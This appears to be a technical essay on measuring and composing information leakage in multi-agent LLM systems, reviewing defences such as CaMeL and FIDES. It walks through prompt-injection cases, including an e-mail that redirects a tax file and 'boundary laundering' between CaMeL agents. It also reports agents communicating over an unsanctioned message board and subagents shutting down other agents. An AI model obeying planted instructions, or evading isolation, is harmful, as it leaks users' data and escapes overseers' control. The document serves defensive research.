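A channel that flips a bit 10% of the time behaves like one that relays the bit 80% of the time and otherwise sends a fresh coin toss, since half of the tosses come out wrong. It therefore multiplies any change in probability by 0.8, which is its coefficient for total variation. For two nearly equal distributions, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the change in probability, so the channel multiplies weak leakage by 0.8², or 0.64. Strong leakage shrinks proportionally more, so the coefficient for both KL divergence and mutual information is 0.64.

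With three of these channels in a row, the coefficient for mutual information is 0.64³, or about 0.26. The table follows a secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Channels passed | Chance the bit is wrong | Total variation | Mutual information | Limit from the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 1 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.53 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 2 | 18% | 0.64 | 0.32 bits | 0.41 bits |
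| 3 | 24% | 0.51 | 0.20 bits | 0.26 bits |

In a network, multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the products can give impossible values. Suppose two parallel relays receive B's bit and pass it to an agent, and the relays and the agent each have a coefficient of 0.8 for total variation. Each route contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the sum is 1.28, although total variation can't exceed 1.

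A better bound treats each component as a gate. With a coefficient of 0.8, the output distributions for any two inputs overlap by at least 0.2, so we can match up the component's random choices in the two cases to make its output the same at least 20% of the time. The gate is closed when the outputs match, because B's change then goes no further through that component. The total variation at A is at most the probability that some route from B to A has only open gates. Here at least one relay is open with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, and the agent is open with probability 0.8, so the bound is 0.96 × 0.8 ≈ 0.77. This assumes that the components make their random choices independently. The bound also works for loops if we count each pass through a component as a separate gate.

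### Where apparent amplification comes from

An engineer may still measure more leakage leaving a component than entering it. One possible cause is that the component has its own access to the secret. Suppose A asks an agent to look up customer 17, who is B, and the agent has permission to read the customer database. A's request contains no information about B, but the answer contains B's record. The leak comes from the agent's permission, so it belongs in the local leakage ε. The engineer has to measure ε for the worst request A could make, because an agent that leaks nothing in response to ordinary questions may still leak B's data in response to that request.

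Shared state can also make a component appear to amplify leakage. In the exclusive-or example, one component outputs the secret bit s masked by a coin toss r. Suppose the coin gives a 1 with probability 0.51. Then the masked bit is 1 with probability 0.51 if s is 0 and 0.49 if s is 1, so its leakage is only 0.02. If the next component has kept a copy of r, it can recover s exactly, and its output has a leakage of 1, an apparent gain of 50. But that component received both the masked bit and r, which together already had a leakage of 1. An engineer who counts everything the component can read as input, including old cache entries and leftover memory, will find no amplification.

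Switching divergence measures can have the same effect. The noisy bit that was right 75% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.55 nats and a Rényi divergence of 0.85 nats at order 2. If an auditor uses KL divergence for the input and order 2 for the output, a component that relays the bit unchanged appears to have a gain of 1.5.

Many studies of AI agents use measures that the data-processing inequality doesn't cover, such as the number of agents that repeat a false claim. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in one agent's instructions and tracked the fraction of agents that adopted it. In the paper's model, an agent is more likely to adopt the error if it hears it from several neighbours, and the spectral radius of the network governs the error's early growth. One planted error can therefore become six copies. If the error were B's secret, six copies would give A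 more chances to see it but would contain no more information than the original.

### The rise in attack success

Fields's main evidence of amplification in a real system comes from *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026). The paper compared agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with agents that call equivalent tools directly, and found a 23–41% rise in prompt-injection success under MCP.

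| Attack | Direct calls | Through MCP | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 1.5 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 1.8 |
| Spread from one tool server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 3.1 |

The reported range of "23–41%" is in percentage points, so the relative increases are larger than it suggests. It also leaves out the smallest difference. But the differences and ratios both compare two designs, whereas a gain compares what leaves a component with what enters it. Neither column measures what enters.

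We can estimate a gain from these figures if we assume that the attacker's goal never happens without an attack. The attacker's text is either present or absent, so the total variation where it enters is 1. Through MCP, the text raises the probability of the attacker's goal from 0 to 0.613, so the gain for this attack is at least 0.613. With direct calls, it is at least 0.197. The gain can't exceed 1 in either design, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

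The comparison is still a good reason to worry about MCP. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the largest difference to the lack of isolation between tool servers, whose outputs all enter the same context window. This lack of isolation would add or strengthen connections in a gain matrix, without requiring any single gain to be above 1.

### Errors that multiply without spreading

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives two other figures that look like gains. The paper compares single agents with four ways of organising groups of agents, in 260 configurations on six benchmarks. It reports that "trace-level" errors grow by a factor of 17.2 when agents work independently, and by a factor of 4.4 when a central agent coordinates them.

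Kim and colleagues attribute the factor of 17.2 to mistakes that reach the final output unchecked, and the smaller factor to central checks that catch errors before the system combines the results. The factor of 17.2 can't be a gain from one agent to another, because independent agents don't exchange messages and the system only combines their outputs at the end. It can be a ratio of failure rates only if a single agent fails less than 6% of the time, since no group can fail more than 100% of the time.

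The ratio of a group's failure rate to a single agent's can exceed 1 even when no error spreads between agents. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that work on separate parts of a task. Their errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. The paper shows that the group's failure rate is at most n times that of one agent. For example, if each of four agents fails 5% of the time, the group fails 18.5% of the time, or 3.7 times as often. If a central checker catches three quarters of the errors, the group's failure rate falls to 4.9%.

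In the corrected small-gain formula, these errors would be part of ε. Lowering the gains between agents would not reduce them, but more accurate agents or better checking would.

### What researchers have measured in agent networks

Three 2026 studies used propagation matrices to describe groups of language-model agents. They measured errors or preferences among agents that were supposed to influence each other, so we can learn little from their results about isolation between tenants. But the studies show what can go wrong when estimating a gain.

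Liu's *Contagion Networks* has the most direct measurements, with three agents and gains of 0.157 to 0.352. Each agent assigns weights to several reasoning strategies. In each round, it tries two strategies and another agent picks the better answer. The winning strategy's weight then rises by 8%, and the losing strategy's falls by 4%. The gain is the distance between the weights before and after 20 rounds, divided by the size of the starting weights.

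This number includes movement from any cause. If an agent starts with equal weights on five strategies and the judge picks winners by tossing a coin, a rough calculation gives a gain of about 0.16, close to the lowest value Liu measured. The highest values are harder to attribute to chance. The gain also depends on the length of the test, and Liu acknowledges that the procedure keeps it well below 1.

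In a control experiment, Liu removed the instructions that gave the agents different preferences. The spectral radius rose from 1.299 to 1.498, or from 0.299 to 0.498 without the entries of 1 that represent each agent's effect on itself. It should have fallen if the instructions were the main cause of the influence. Liu concludes that preferences built into the shared model matter more than the instructions. That may be right, but a common tendency in the model could also move every agent in the same direction without any agent influencing another. To distinguish these explanations, an engineer would need to change only one agent's preference and measure how the others change.

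*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* reports a larger experiment, in which six agents based on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. In each round, the agents could read answers their neighbours had given in the previous round. The table gives the results under attack, without any defence. The reproduction number is the sum of the matrix entries for the links into an agent, averaged over all agents.

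| Layout | Reported growth in false claims | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| Fully connected | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| A few hubs with many links | 1.45 | 1.21 |

No single link in this model can have a gain above 1, because each matrix entry is a probability. A formula calculates each entry from the sender's confidence, the disagreement between the agents and the layout. In the fully connected group, the reproduction number still exceeds 1, at 1.13, because each agent has five neighbours and the links average about 0.23 each.

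In the ring, false claims increased even though the reproduction number was below 1. The linear model allows this because agents also make new errors, so a reproduction number below 1 doesn't mean that the error rate will fall. For example, if the links into each agent add up to 0.86, the error rate rises 18% between the first and fifth rounds when the new errors in each round equal about a fifth of the first-round level.

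Some of the paper's growth figures are inconsistent with its round-by-round results. The paper defines growth as the rate of false claims in the last round divided by the rate in the first. It reports growth of 1.45 for an attack that corrupts the fact-checker, but the round-by-round rate for this attack rises from 0.089 to 0.164, a factor of 1.84. For the other two attacks, it reports growth of 1.28 and 1.12, but the round-by-round results give 1.78 and 1.58. Growth is also a poor guide to overall reliability. In the main comparison, the undefended group had a growth factor of 1.34, but its rate of false claims, 0.118, was lower than the 0.131 of a single agent.

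*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* tests whether the layout alone can predict how errors accumulate. Agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct updated a small record, including a number, over 12 steps. In the chain, a single agent handled each step. In the star, four agents proposed an update and a judge combined their proposals. In the mesh, the agents criticised each other's proposals and then voted. Each layout had 100 trials per condition. The table gives the spectral radius of the paper's inverse matrix, which reflects the layout and not the agents' behaviour.

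| Layout | Spectral radius | Total error over 12 steps | Change in the final number after a change of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 | 238 |
| Mesh | 10 | 1,241 | 247 |
| Star | 10 | 1,184 | 444 |

The chain had the smallest spectral radius and the largest total error. The paper explains this with a model in which every agent adds its own random error. The chain passes all of these errors on, while the star and mesh average over four agents, which should halve the error. The chain's measured error was 1.7 to 1.8 times that of the other layouts, which fits the explanation fairly well, although three layouts and one small model are not much evidence. The result also agrees with the corrected formula, in which no leakage circulates in a chain but the leakage added by each component still accumulates.

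In the last column of the table, a change of 15 in the input grew 16 to 30 times by the end, which may be strong amplification. The data-processing inequality does not forbid this, because the growth is in numerical distance. The agents also sampled their answers at random, so two runs could have ended with different numbers even without the change. To find how much of the growth came from the change, an engineer would have to subtract the difference between pairs of unchanged runs.

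### Why tests miss the worst case

The small-gain formula needs an upper limit on the gain for every possible input, but a test shows only that the gain is at least as large as the value observed. For example, if an engineer tests the noisy channel with a bit that is fully known on arrival, the mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, which suggests a gain of 0.53. The worst-case gain is 0.64, and it occurs only when the leakage is very weak.

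With an agent, the error can be much larger. Suppose an agent copies the text of a web page into its answer if the page contains one particular phrase, and otherwise ignores the text. If one page in a million contains the phrase, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including such a page, so the engineer will almost certainly measure a gain of zero. But if B knows the phrase and writes the page, the gain is 1. A search by skilled attackers may find the phrase and raise the estimate, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such phrase exists.

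For total variation, the worst case is the pair of individual inputs whose output distributions differ most. An engineer therefore only has to compare pairs of prompts, but there are far too many to check. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens.

For most useful components, we can find the answer without testing. If a component always gives one answer to one prompt and a different answer to another, its worst-case gain for total variation is 1. This applies to a model that always picks the most likely token, and to an agent that reacts only to coarse features of its input, if B can change those features. The first example assumed a gain of 0.5 for such an agent, which would need further justification, such as randomness in the agent's decisions or a proof that B can influence only some of the features.

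A guaranteed gain of 0.5 is a severe restriction because it requires the output distributions for any two prompts to overlap by at least half. A translation agent could hardly meet this requirement and still translate correctly. Replacing the output with random text half the time would provide the guarantee, but few customers would accept such an unreliable agent.

For components that have to be accurate, limiting how much information can pass is usually more practical. If an agent can return only "yes" or "no", each reply reveals at most one bit about B, however much B's data affects the choice. The agent's gain can still be 1, since that one bit may be all that leaked into it. But the limit holds for every input, so nobody has to find the worst one by testing.

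## Sequential composition: chains of model and tool calls

When an agent answers a request through a series of tool calls, each result stays in the context window for every later call. Fields's first lemma covers such chains. The lemma uses both the gains discussed in the previous section and a second set of numbers, which makes up most of the bound in long chains.

### The lemma term by term

For a chain of k actions, the lemma puts the leakage at the end at no more than

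Σ δᵢ × γᵢ₊₁ × … × γₖ + Σ Ξᵢⱼ.

Here δᵢ is the local leakage of action i (ε in the earlier examples) and γᵢ is its gain. The first sum carries each action's local leakage forward through the gains of all later actions. The second sum has an interaction term, Ξᵢⱼ, for every pair of actions. This term is the extra leakage at action j because the output of the earlier action i is in the shared context.

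Suppose an agent takes ten actions, each with a gain of 1 and a local leakage of 0.01, and each pair of actions has an interaction term of 0.01. The first sum is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. Ten actions form 45 pairs, so the second sum is 0.45 and the bound is 0.55. With 14 actions the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits total variation. For ten actions, lowering every gain to 0.5 reduces the first sum to 0.02, but the second stays at 0.45, so the bound only falls to 0.47.

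The first sum matches the corrected small-gain formula for a chain, so it conflicts with Fields's own main theorem, whose bound is too low.

The second sum seems to omit a factor. The third action passes on any extra leakage that the first output causes at the second action, so the third action's gain should multiply that leakage. This doesn't matter as long as no gain exceeds 1, which is always true in total variation for actions that only process what they receive.

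### Why a shared context adds leakage

The interaction of 0.01 in the example is invented because Fields publishes no limit on Ξ, though he says the licensed proof contains one. Without that limit, nobody can use the lemma to calculate a bound for a real agent.

An engineer can avoid the interaction terms by measuring each action in the worst context that earlier actions could leave. The ten local leakages then add up to at most 0.10, and every Ξ is zero. Interaction terms appear when the engineer tests the actions in a cleaner context than the real one. They measure the gap between the test and the live chain, which can be as large as 1.

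For example, suppose one action looks up customer records on request. In a test with a clean context, it never looks up B's record. In the live chain, a web page from three steps earlier contains a request for that record, and the action looks it up. Jing and colleagues describe the same pattern in their survey of attacks on tools: a single call may look harmless even though the whole sequence is unsafe.

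Counting pairwise interactions may not be enough either. Suppose the first two actions each write a coin toss into the context, and the third holds B's secret bit XORed with both tosses. The third action XORs the bit it holds with every coin toss in the context and shows A the result. In the full chain both tosses are present, so they cancel and A sees the secret. If only one is present, A sees a fair coin toss, so an auditor who tests the actions two at a time finds no leakage and sets every interaction term to zero.

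### The right tools and the wrong recipient

Fields claims that all interaction terms vanish if every action perfectly meets AI-4, the clause on an agent's choice of tools. He gives this as the formal reason for putting AI-4 first in agent systems.

Suppose A tells an agent, "Find my accountant's address in my inbox and send her the tax file." The agent reads the mail and then sends the file, whatever the inbox contains, so it meets AI-4 exactly. But B has sent A an e-mail that gives B's address as the accountant's, and the agent sends the file there. The output of the first action raises the probability that B receives the file from 0 to 1, so the interaction term for this pair is 1 and the claim is false.

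The clause permits this, since Fields explicitly allows untrusted content to influence a tool's arguments. He may mean a stronger condition, such as zero leakage of every kind at every action. That would eliminate the interaction terms, but the agent could no longer summarise an e-mail, because the summary depends on what the sender wrote.

An agent's control flow is the choice and order of its tool calls, and its data flow is the path each piece of data takes through them. AI-4 covers only control flow. To keep the tax file from B, a system must also track where the address came from.

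### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects both flows. It builds on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, which divides the agent's work between two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program to carry out the task. A quarantined model, which has no access to privileged tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and keeps the extracted text away from the privileged model.

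This separation prevents an injected instruction from adding a tool call, but it doesn't protect the address. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the pattern to agents that operate a computer, also notes that the separation alone does not necessarily guarantee anything about manipulated data. CaMeL therefore labels each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the label records the value's sources and who may read it, and the interpreter checks the labels against policies before each tool call.

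*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL in a formal language for agents, in which a recipient's address that the quarantined model takes from an untrusted e-mail keeps its untrusted label. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would therefore stop the tax file from going to B. The paper also proves a form of noninterference for its language, under which a change to untrusted data cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. The designer still has to write the policy, and the theorem gives no protection here if the policy doesn't test the recipient.

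*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that also uses labels and hides untrusted results from the main model. The label on a text that draws on two documents combines the restrictions of both. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read the other, only B and C may read the text. The text counts as trusted only if both documents are. A policy can then require the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient to be trusted, while allowing untrusted text in the message itself.

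The two designs differ in how they handle a task that depends on what the agent finds. CaMeL's program is complete before any tool returns data. It can contain branches, such as "if the e-mail asks for a meeting, create one", and untrusted data can determine which branch runs, though such a program breaks AI-4. But CaMeL can't carry out a to-do list if the items are unknown until the agent opens it. FIDES lets the main model open a hidden result, but treats all the model's decisions after that as untrusted, which may block later calls.

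FIDES can also ask the quarantined model a question with only a few possible answers. For example, it might ask whether an e-mail contains a meeting request and show the main model only the "yes" or "no". The label records that the answer has two possible values, and a policy may accept it for that reason. The previous section recommended limiting information in this way, but the label does not track the number of answers. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so 20 answers look as harmless as one, although together they can distinguish about a million cases.

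### What the guarantees leave out

Costa and colleagues prove that their basic method of tracking labels satisfies explicit secrecy, which means that if someone replaces the secret data with other data and makes the system go through the same steps, everything an outsider may see stays the same. Noninterference is stricter because it also covers what an outsider can learn from which steps the system takes. For example, if an agent calls one tool when B's medical test is positive and another when it is negative, anyone who can see which tool ran learns the result, even if neither call contains it. Explicit secrecy allows this kind of leak, which can carry up to 30 bits over ten calls with a choice of eight tools each.

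Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property deliberately. They argue that noninterference would in effect prevent an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects once it has used one that may read secrets. This is a fair point about useful agents, but their choice means that FIDES does not establish zero leakage between principals. The proof also leaves out timing and the length of network packets, and treats the model as deterministic.

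CaMeL and FIDES assume that the user, the main model and the tools are trustworthy, and that attacks arrive only in the data that tools return. Neither guarantee covers a malicious tool or a malicious instruction in a tool's description. The guarantees also require the labels to be correct.

Even when all of this holds, interactions between actions remain. An e-mail can contain an instruction that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. The agent still sends the summary to the right person, which need not violate any policy. But the e-mail's sender has changed A's result completely, so the total variation could be close to 1. Labels reduce the interaction to zero only for the choices a policy protects, such as the recipient.

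### Benchmark results and the cost in usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated environments. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The counts of successful attacks exclude cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored, and the percentages show the share of tasks completed without an attack under way.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
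|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Labels and policies, nothing hidden | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The policies stop the attacks but also keep the agent from completing some tasks. Hiding the data recovers some of those tasks, but the loss is still large. Averaged over the four environments, the unprotected agent completes about 84% of the tasks and FIDES with policies completes about 50%.

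The zeros are less impressive than they look, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted whenever at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The operator of a live system doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use. Costa and colleagues also treated attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions as harmless and excluded them, but such attacks count as leakage under the definition used for tenants A and B.

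Better models reduce the loss in task completion. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The completion rates are therefore out of date for current models. The protection comes from the labels and policies, so it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. In practice, an unprotected agent asks a person to approve every consequential action, while a protected one has to ask only when a policy check fails. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the model knows the policies and plans around them. The next table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent, running on o3-mini, completed when it could not ask a person for approval.

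| Agent | Tasks completed without human approval |
|---|---|
| No labels, approval needed for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels and policies | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

When people could approve actions, FIDES with the newer o4-mini completed 75.7% of the tasks and needed 36.8 approvals across the benchmark. Prudentia completed 73.2% and needed 19.2. Prudentia saves approvals partly by asking the user to vouch for a whole text instead of each action based on it, so a to-do list with ten items takes one approval rather than ten. Each approval also carries more risk, because an injected instruction that the user overlooks becomes trusted along with the rest of the text. The experiment assumes that a person would catch every attack, though Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that people who see too many approval requests start approving them without thinking.

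On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, attackers diverted the unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia blocked every attack without requesting approval, and with every model it completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent. But the user tasks in WASP are posting a comment or upvoting a post, and the agent can do both without opening untrusted text.

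### Protected agents in an unprotected chain

CaMeL was designed for one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that its protection does not hold when agents call each other as tools. In the paper's example, three agents each run CaMeL with GPT-5.2. An orchestrator takes the user's request and delegates the work, a database agent reads a table of job applicants, and a notification agent can send Slack messages and e-mails. The user asks for a summary of the applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the table to e-mail the data to an outside address.

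1. The database agent returns the table to the orchestrator. Its program is the same with and without the planted text.
2. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarises the table, and the planted instruction survives in the summary. The orchestrator's program doesn't change either.
3. The orchestrator inserts the summary into its request to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the planted text as a trusted instruction and adds a call that e-mails the data to the attacker.

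Each agent followed a program based only on what it treated as trusted, yet the attacker changed what the system did. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. They also argue that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask agents to do, control-flow integrity fails for the whole system whenever there is more than one agent and some tool returns untrusted data.

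Fields's rule for messages between agents also fails in this example. Under that rule, an agent treats a message from another agent as untrusted unless someone has verified the sender's context integrity. The orchestrator would pass this check because the attack never altered its choice of tools, so the notification agent would trust the message that carries the attack.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the three agents without policies on data. The orchestrator's interpreter still had the summary's label when it called the notification agent, so a policy could have stopped the call. But a policy that bans untrusted text from requests to other agents would also have stopped the legitimate summary for Julie. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data through separate channels and passes the labels along. The receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instruction.

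On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent separately was enough against nearly all the attacks in the benchmark. But the average over a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence about what can happen when an attacker targets the boundary itself, as the planted instruction in the applicant table does. Multi-CaMeL makes the agents less useful, though only modestly with the strongest of the five models tested.

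Other combinations of defences can lose information in the same way. *CONTINUITY* (2026) points out that defences for agents guarantee different things and can't replace each other. A tool that tracks where data came from may not control every route by which data can leave, and a permission to send e-mail may not specify the recipient. One component can also discard the record of a value's origin before another needs it for a policy check.

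### Measurements on chains of tools and agents

Maloyan and Namiot compared the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with direct tool calls and also measured how attacks spread when several tool servers share a context. With one malicious server, attacks succeeded at the following rates.

| Servers connected | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 67.1% |
| 5 | 78.3% |

Each additional server reduces the attack's chance of failure by about a fifth, as expected if each one gives the malicious server one more separate opportunity. If every pair of servers contributed equally, as every pair of actions does in the ten-action example, the attack would have succeeded about 95% of the time with five servers. Servers aren't actions, so this doesn't test the lemma directly, but it suggests that the number of pairs may overstate the danger when only one participant is hostile.

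Maloyan and Namiot also measured what isolation between servers costs.

| Flow of data between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only with the user's approval | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| None | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The paper proposes an extension to the protocol that asks for the user's approval by default, and reports that 8.7% of attacks that spread between servers succeed under it. That figure is for a setting that allows no flow at all, so the extension may not achieve it while completing 87.4% of tasks. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all several generations old.

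A model's resistance can also depend on who seems to be asking. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would run a harmful program on the machine that hosted them. Seventeen did so when asked directly, 15 when the request was in a document that the agent retrieved, and all 18 when the request came from another agent. An engineer who tests a model only through its user interface could therefore overestimate its safety inside a group of agents. In a gain matrix, a model needs a separate entry for each kind of sender.

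Other papers give lower figures for attacks between agents. Fields cites 82.4%, and Maloyan and Namiot cite 84.6% from the same study. These would match 14 of 17 models and 11 of 13, so they may come from earlier versions of the study that tested fewer models. In any version, the figure is the share of models that an attacker can compromise, not the probability that a given attack succeeds, so it can't serve as a gain.

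Agents that create other agents lengthen the chain while it is running. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, examined what a new subagent receives from its parent in OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. They found four kinds of failure. Subagents inherited the parent's memory without restriction, had access to resources their task didn't require, kept using outdated memory after the parent's memory had changed, and could shut down agents they had no authority over. All four also occurred with models from five other vendors, so Cai and colleagues attribute them to the framework rather than any one model.

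They propose that a framework should let a subagent hold only the memory that its mode of inheritance allows and use only the resources assigned to its role. These rules would limit the damage from an attack, but a system that follows them can still spread one. One permitted mode lets a subagent inherit everything, including any instruction an attacker has planted in its parent's memory. The resource rule limits a subagent's access according to its role, not its parent's access, so by itself it doesn't stop a compromised parent from creating a subagent with more access than its own.

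## Parallel composition: many principals served at once

Fields's second lemma covers parallel composition, but it contains two conditions that don't agree.

### One lemma with two limits

The lemma considers b principals whose requests a GPU processes together. According to Fields, the whole system is isolated if no principal contaminates another by more than the limit for the tier. He then adds that the limit for each pair has to shrink as the batch grows:

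ε(pair) ≤ ε(system)/(b − 1).

In his example, 32 principals share a batch and the system limit is 0.01 nats, so each pair may leak at most 0.01/31, or about 0.00032 nats. Without the division, each pair could leak the full 0.01 nats. Every pair could then leak 0.005 nats and stay within the limit, though that is more than 15 times what the divided limit allows.

The two limits may be meant for different promises. If a provider promises A only that no single neighbour will leak more than 0.01 nats, the undivided limit restates that promise. If the promise covers everything the 31 neighbours can do to A together, the limit has to be divided to some extent. Fields's summary of the lemma multiplies the largest pairwise value by b − 1, so he probably means the second promise.

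Even the divided limit is too weak for that. Suppose each of the 31 neighbours adds 1 millisecond to A's delay when busy, and unrelated Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. One neighbour then causes a KL divergence of 1²/(2 × 40²), or 0.00031 nats, which is within the divided limit. If all 31 are busy at once, the delay shifts by 31 milliseconds and the divergence is 31²/(2 × 40²), or 0.30 nats, which is 30 times the system limit. The divergence grows with the square of the shift, so adding up the pairwise divergences greatly underestimates the total. Total variation doesn't have this problem. Each neighbour changes it by about 0.010 and all of them together change it by 0.30, just under the sum.

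Fields says that the withheld proof also covers independent contamination, where the factor is √(b − 1) instead of b − 1. With that factor, each pair could leak 0.01/√31, or 0.0018 nats. But the Rényi divergences of independent signals add up in full, so if A receives one from each of its 31 neighbours, the total is 0.056 nats, over five times the limit of 0.01.

### Neighbours who act together

The leakage an engineer measures between two principals also depends on what the others are doing at the time. Suppose the GPU can fit A's request alongside one long prompt but not two, and B and C each send a long prompt 1% of the time. If C behaves as usual during the test, a long prompt from B raises the probability that A has to wait from 0 to 1%, so B's leakage to A is 0.01, and C's is the same. But if B and C deliberately send long prompts at the same time, A always waits, and their joint leakage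 is 1.

Pairwise leakage can even be zero. Suppose B and C each supply a random bit, and A's result is the exclusive-or of the two. As with the masked bit in the earlier example, neither bit alone affects the distribution of A's result, but together they determine the result.

Testing larger groups doesn't solve the problem. If the result depends on the parity of 31 random bits, each supplied by a different neighbour, no group of 30 can affect its distribution, but all 31 together determine it. One attacker can form a coalition alone by opening several accounts. Parties can also coordinate through a channel that the designers never listed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

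### Leakage given everything else

The chain rule for mutual information gives the correct way to add two channels. If X is a secret, and Y₁ and Y₂ are two things A observes, then

I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁).

The last term is the information in Y₂ for someone who already knows Y₁. This is what an auditor has to limit, and it can be larger or smaller than the information in Y₂ alone. For the random bits of B and C, the rule gives

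I(B, C; A's result) = I(B; A's result) + I(C; A's result | B) = 0 + 1 bit.

An auditor who adds the two separate values gets 0 bits. Adding can also overstate what A learns. A fast response and a count of cached tokens may both reveal that a prompt was in the cache. If each gives A one bit on its own, the sum is two bits, but A learns only one because the second observation repeats the first.

Adding the separate values is safe if the observations are independent once the secret is fixed, for example because each channel has its own noise. Then I(X; Y₂ | Y₁) is at most I(X; Y₂). Requests in the same batch share a scheduler, a memory pool and sometimes a random seed, so an engineer can't assume this independence.

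Mutual information also averages over what the neighbours usually do, and a coalition can choose to behave unusually. A safer rule requires that, for any fixed behaviour of the other neighbours, a change by one neighbour never alters the probability of anything A observes by more than ε. If we then change the 31 neighbours one at a time, each step contributes at most ε, so by the triangle inequality for total variation the joint effect is at most 31ε. Fields's division by b − 1 is correct under this rule. Both examples with B and C fail the rule, as they should, because one neighbour's change can decide A's result when the other's behaviour is fixed.

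The rule is hard to verify by testing. Even if each of the 30 neighbours could do only two things, there would be 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations to test. In practice the guarantee has to come from the system's design.

### Privacy guarantees that add up

The definition of differential privacy includes the same requirement. It limits the effect of changing one record, whatever the other records contain, and here each neighbour's data can count as one record. The limit grows with the number of records changed, as in the example of the hospital with 1,000 records, so the limit for a coalition of k neighbours is kε.

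One principal's data may also pass through many components, each with its own guarantee. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Wang, 2021) reviews the theorems for this case. Under the basic composition theorem, the limits add up, so 100 components with ε = 0.01 each have a joint limit of 1.0. If each component also allows an extra probability δ, the δs add up too.

The advanced theorem gives a lower limit in exchange for a small extra δ. At each step, the observation A makes may count as evidence for or against a guess about B. If B's data has little effect, the evidence points in the wrong direction almost as often as in the right one, and most of it cancels. The typical total then grows with √k rather than k, and δ covers the rare cases where the evidence happens to line up. In its usual explicit form, the joint limit is

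ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 steps and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.53 + 0.01, or about 0.54. With these values of ε and δ, the theorem is worse than simple addition for fewer than 29 steps, and only slightly better for 31 steps, where it gives 0.30 instead of 0.31.

Another method uses Rényi divergences. A step with limit ε has a divergence of at most αε²/2 at order α, and the divergences of successive steps add up. Mironov's conversion turns their sum into a limit in the usual form, and an engineer can choose the order that makes this limit lowest, which here is α ≈ 54. The optimal theorem gives the lowest limit that follows from the steps' guarantees alone. Vadhan and Wang state it as a sum that a computer can evaluate.

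| Method (own calculation) | Joint limit for 100 steps with ε = 0.01 | Extra probability δ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.00 | 0 |
| Advanced | 0.54 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Rényi | 0.53 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Optimal | 0.39 | 10⁻⁶ |

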